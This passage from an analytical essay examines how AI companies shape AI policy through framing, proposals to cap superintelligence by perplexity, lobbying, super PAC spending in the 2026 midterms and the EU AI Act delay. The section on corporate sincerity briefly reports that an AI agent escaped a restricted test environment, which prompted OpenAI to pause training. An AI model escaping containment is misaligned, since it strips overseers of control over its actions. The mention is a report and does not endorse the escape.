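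This reading fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, whose position became more favorable after the bill changed. The dates also complicate the claim about politicians. The eight Democrats wrote on August 15, six days before Amodei's letter and the press reports of OpenAI's letter. Parts of the industry had objected for months, so the members of Congress may have learned the argument from companies, but they were not following OpenAI or Anthropic. Representatives from a state with a large technology industry may also have worried about its economy on their own.

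### The proposals of late 2026

By the end of 2026, the leading companies were proposing limits on their own technology. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit.

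The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Models with lower perplexity predict the next word better and tend to be more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure a week earlier and published the company's own figures.

OpenAI thus defined the problem as a loss of human control, proposed the unit of measurement, and named agreement among AI companies as the remedy. OpenAI's earlier *AI progress and recommendations* also asks the leading companies to agree on shared safety principles. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technology writer Downes (2026) calls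 the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits."

That criticism is a little harsh on an opening proposal, and Altman and Brockman also say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But if governments take up the proposal as it stands, they will start with a problem, a measure and a list of participants that a company chose. Fuchs calls influence over that starting point discursive power, whether or not the choices are good.

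OpenAI's language has changed in a way that could also constrain the company. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and concluded, "So we have to get it right." In 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. Not building it had become an option, and critics can quote the 2026 statement if OpenAI goes ahead without adequate safeguards.

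Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed Pachocki's article, published Anthropic's equivalent figures and offered to collaborate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defines the danger more narrowly, as AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. He also disputes the use of perplexity as a measure, because it reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining results but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning,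 which has alignment problems of its own.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three other quantities: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The two companies have sound technical reasons for disagreeing about what to measure, but both think companies should supply the measurements.

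Outsiders have joined the argument. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a perplexity limit would be good but that companies could game it, and that other ways of slowing development would be better. They can criticize the measure because OpenAI published its figures. Access to evidence is often more restricted. In autumn 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

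Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a safety reason for a company worried about a race, but it is also a commercial reason because those developers are competitors. Readers have to trust METR about much of the reasoning, but METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered, which makes its account more trustworthy than a company's description of itself.

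### Conviction and strategy

AI companies may warn about danger because they believe it is real. Many people who would gain nothing from a company's success have the same fears. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence with current techniques would lead to human extinction. Larsen and colleagues call slowing down "extremely necessary and urgent." These critics want stronger measures than the companies have offered, so their concern is unlikely to be a product of corporate messaging.

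Concern is also common among employees. In July 2026, more than 1,200 staff at companies including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, some of them senior executives, signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026). Companies have supported government action too. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. A year earlier, Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

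Sincere warnings can still exercise discursive power, since a person who believes a warning may deliver it more persuasively than one who doesn't. A company's sincerity still matters because it affects how the company will behave when safety becomes expensive. Several kinds of behavior provide evidence of sincerity, which can't be observed directly.

The most useful evidence is support for rules that put the speaker at a disadvantage. Voluntary sacrifices count for a little, but companies choose them and can stop making them. On the day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at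 a real competitive cost," after an AI agent escaped a restricted test environment. Pachocki admitted that publishing the perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

A company's support for a binding rule is better evidence, if the rule would change what the company does. SB 53 is a weak test because Anthropic said the law would formalize practices it already followed. SB 1047 was a stronger test, and Anthropic's support for it was hesitant. Even a costly rule can benefit a large company if it hurts smaller rivals more. The strongest evidence would therefore be a company's support for a law expected to hurt it more than its competitors. None of these examples clearly meets that standard.

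Researchers can also compare a company's statements before and after a general principle becomes a draft law. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all became more critical at that point. The comparison needs care because a company may support regulation and sincerely think a particular bill is bad. Such a company should be able to name a binding alternative it would accept and campaign for it.

A third kind of evidence is whether a company keeps its position when the political mood changes. AI Now's account implies that companies would talk less about safety when governments turn against regulation. OpenAI's 2025 request for relief from state laws fits that account, but the calls by OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 for slower development do not, because President Trump was still hostile to regulation. Political convenience may still help explain why OpenAI's most detailed proposal was for an agreement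 among companies, which would not require Congress to pass anything.

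## Whether framing changes policy: interviews, experiments and outcomes

A company can repeat an argument for years without changing the law, and when the law does change, the cause may be something else. Critics who think that AI companies have changed policy for the worse usually call the result regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers caused it. By this definition, a bad law passed without industry influence isn't capture, and neither is a good law that a company persuaded officials to pass.

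A company exercises discursive power when it persuades people, even if what it says is true or it still loses the vote. Regulatory capture can happen without persuasion, as when an official weakens a rule in the hope of getting a job at the company.

Capture can make rules too weak, or so strict that they shut out a company's rivals. The economist George Stigler made the strict version famous in 1971. Established firms may welcome costly requirements, such as licenses, because newcomers can't afford to meet them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies a related theory to AI. The theory is called "bootleggers and Baptists," after the smugglers and preachers who both favored bans on selling alcohol. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, whose sincere moral case can help businesses that would profit from the rules. The comparison also needs a bootlegger, a company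 that backs a rule because it would hurt rivals. Such a company is hard to find in the fight over California's SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed and Anthropic supported only hesitantly.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak or absent rules. Effects on competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews. One expert said that AI developers were not yet making enough money from their products to seek protection through regulation. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The first expert's point no longer holds, since the leading developers now have large revenues to protect.

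### What experts and public comments reveal

Much of the influence on AI policy is private, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people in a position to see it. In January and February 2024, they spoke with congressional staff, academics, and members of think tanks and other civil-society groups. Most interviewees were in the United States, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each of them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

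Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which industry funding affects research, came up in 10. Companies' control over information about their systems came up in 9, and media capture in 7.

The interviewees used "agenda-setting" to include keeping issues off the agenda, which Fuchs would call structural power, but also other tactics. These included telling officials that regulation would mean losing an "arms race" with China, presenting safety and innovation as opposites, and publishing voluntary policies that then became the starting point for legislation. Fuchs would call much of this second group discursive power. In seven interviews, people also mentioned status, the belief that those who build AI understand it best and should be heard first, which is very close to what Fuchs calls political authority.

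These counts show how many interviews mentioned a mechanism, not how well it worked. People who see a mechanism on a list may also be more likely to name it. Several interviewees described public relations campaigns, including one that cost a trade association $25 million, but they couldn't say how effective the campaigns were. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. The interviews predate the second Trump administration, so they are best treated as a baseline for 2024.

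Companies' control over information is easier to check in public records. When an American agency proposes a rule or asks for advice, anyone can submit a written comment. A company that knows more than its regulator could use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed very short comments and mass mailings, leaving 2,664, and used language models to extract the sources each one cited.

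Businesses cited less than most other groups. At equal length, comments from universities, civil-society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were not reliably more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Of the 38 commenters who produced 55 percent of all self-citations, ten were businesses.

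Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry overwhelm regulators with information. This seems right, but a citation count is a rough measure of information. A company can describe its own systems from direct knowledge without citing anybody, and a regulator may find that description more useful than ten journal articles. The business category also includes firms that don't develop AI. Trade associations, which often represent the same firms, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to them.

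The comments also don't show whether anyone in government changed their plans, because many of the proposals have not yet produced a rule. Tran and colleagues cite research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the time that agencies referred to public comments, they did not change the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, partly to protect themselves in court, so a mention of a company's argument in an official document is weak evidence that the argument changed policy.

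### Experiments on public opinion

Experiments can show whether a message changes minds, because researchers decide at random who receives it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test arguments like those AI companies make, but none measures whether a company's own message changes people's support for regulation.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, its environmental costs, or nothing. Participants then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from −100 to 100. Those who read nothing averaged about 42. The negative text raised support by 5.4 points. The positive text lowered it by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists lower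 support for regulation among the effects of positive messages.

The same texts had much larger effects on beliefs. On another 200-point scale, the positive text made people's view of AI's environmental impact 20.5 points more favorable, and the negative text made it 29.4 points less favorable. The positive text barely changed support for regulation, but it raised support for subsidizing AI-enabled heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points. A company that advertises the benefits of AI may therefore find it easier to win subsidies than to turn people against regulation. These effects came from a single short text about the environment, and a campaign that lasts for years could do more.

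*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025) reports three experiments on AI Now's concern that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more worried about present harms to begin with. This is good evidence that the warnings don't distract the public, but they might still distract legislators, who have time for only a few hearings and bills.

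Warnings about extinction are also a poor way to win mass support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. If companies benefit from warning about superintelligence, the benefit probably comes more from their reputation with officials and journalists than from popular demand.

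The innovation framing has a different difficulty, because most people already favor safety. In a December 2025 experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal randomly combined a goal (innovation or safety), a regulator (government or technology companies) and a level (national or international). People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as the preference for government over company control. Respondents leaned toward safety in every country, though the result in China was not statistically significant.

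Lundgren and Tallberg measured preferences and did not test messages, but their results suggest how strong a preference a message would have to overcome. They also found that people with high incomes, high education and professional jobs favored safety less strongly than others did. Policymakers tend to come from that group, so they may be more receptive to the innovation framing than the general public is. The study made people choose between innovation and safety, as the innovation framing does, so respondents had no way to reject the trade-off itself, although most rejected the conclusion that companies draw from it.

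In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) report a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, the proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Respondents read quotations from prominent people without being told who had said them. A statement by David Sacks about helping American companies win by "getting a lot of red tape out of the way" won 35 percent agreement and 21 percent disagreement. Sam Altman's praise of AI's benefits for science did slightly better, at 38 and 18 percent. People split almost evenly on the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to show moral discernment, though such a call is hard to oppose. The survey measured agreement with each statement but did not test whether reading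 it changed anyone's mind.

Toscano and Stone also ran a randomized test, telling each respondent that a local candidate of one party held one position on AI. Candidates of both parties gained support when they wanted AI companies to be liable for harms to children. A candidate's support for preemption made little difference to Republican voters nationally but put off Republicans in the six states the survey covered in depth. The researchers admit that people are not very good at predicting how they will vote.

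A person can want the United States to win the AI race with China and also want stricter regulation, so two polls that seem to conflict are compatible. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's view of a race for dominance. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters in a Change Research survey preferred stricter regulation even when the question warned that China might take the lead. Pew Research Center (2026) found a partisan divide, with 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats saying it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

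Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them still supported a binding international agreement, which conflicts with the race framing. Respondents also did not believe many of the claims in a "techno-optimistic" script about AI's benefits.

Industry-friendly messages sometimes work. The consultancy Teneo tested several arguments for AI in Britain and found that one raised support for AI from 45 to 56 percent (*Persuasion with Precision*, 2026). That argument was also the most persuasive among members of Parliament. Teneo sells communication advice, so it has a reason to stress the value of persuasion, and supporting AI is not the same as opposing rules for it. Still, an 11-point increase is large, and the other arguments produced no measurable change.

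### The delay to the EU's AI Act

In Europe, companies got much of what they had asked for. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act. A European Commission spokesperson said at the time that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one in November. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, had been due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

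The companies' wording is harder to trace than their request. The Commission described its proposal as "simplification" rather than a clock-stop. Industry groups also used that word, and critics have accused the Commission of adopting their agenda. But the Commission was already trying to simplify rules in areas well beyond AI. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had argued in a 2024 report for the Commission that complex regulation was holding back European technology companies. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Officials who want economic growth can reach the same position as business without being influenced by it, as Bieling's objection to Fuchs would predict.

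There was also a practical reason for delay. The AI Act relies on technical standards to set out in detail how companies can comply, and the European standards bodies had missed their deadline for writing them. If the duties had been enforced on time, companies would not have known what would satisfy the law. That was reason enough for some postponement, whatever companies wanted. To separate the causes, a researcher would need to know when officials first favored a delay and who had spoken to them by then.

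The delay does not clearly meet either part of the definition of capture. It leaves people without some protections for at least sixteen months, but duties that nobody knew how to meet might not have protected them much. The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Germans were among the strongest supporters of safety over innovation, so the delay does not look like a response to public demand, at least in the EU's largest country.

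### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

American companies and investors tried a more direct method, a $100 million super PAC called Leading the Future, which was announced in a press release in August 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate its spending with candidates. The group's funders included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who co-wrote the company's November 2026 call for limits on superintelligence. According to The Argument, the group copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that paid for advertisements against politicians who opposed the industry. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had entered nearly 30 races by June 2026.

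Many of the advertisements had little to do with AI. Those in Illinois praised Democratic candidates for supporting the Affordable Care Act, according to Political Bytes (2026), and others elsewhere were about immigration. KION reported that a Texas advertisement from Leading the Future's network called the Republican candidate Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly. Advertisements like these are a use of instrumental power, because they help friendly candidates and warn hostile ones without trying to change anyone's view of AI. Leaving AI out suggests that the group's strategists did not expect the innovation framing to win votes, though it doesn't prove that the framing is unpopular, since campaigns usually talk about what voters care about most.

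An offshoot called Build American AI came closer to exercising discursive power. It planned a multimillion-dollar campaign of issue advertisements favoring federal rules for AI instead of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

Candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs did badly where the money could have mattered. The groups together spent $250 million, most of it on competitive races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that by the morning after the election, their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races already called. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. A later analysis by White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, said the groups' successes came in races they were always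 going to win. These totals combine two industries, but the AI groups' own results were also poor. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans they supported lost, as did their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina.

Democrats won control of Congress, so many of these Republicans might have lost anyway, and their defeats don't prove that voters were rejecting the industry. Anger over AI data centers did contribute to Democratic victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). The spending may even have backfired, since Axios reported in June that it had made AI a more visible issue and that candidates who favored safety regulation were "far from silenced." *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October the AI groups were changing tactics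 in response to opposition from both parties. The defeats also can't show how many politicians avoided the subject of AI for fear of becoming a target.

The industry was campaigning against public opinion. AP-NORC titled its October 2026 poll report *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Yet President Trump had signed an order directing officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national policy for AI companies. One explanation is that companies' arguments persuade officials more than they persuade voters. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the China specialist Samm Sacks says of Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Federal preemption of state laws is a counterexample. Trump's administration argued that state laws endangered an industry vital to national security, but by January 2026 Republican leaders had twice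 failed to get preemption through Congress.
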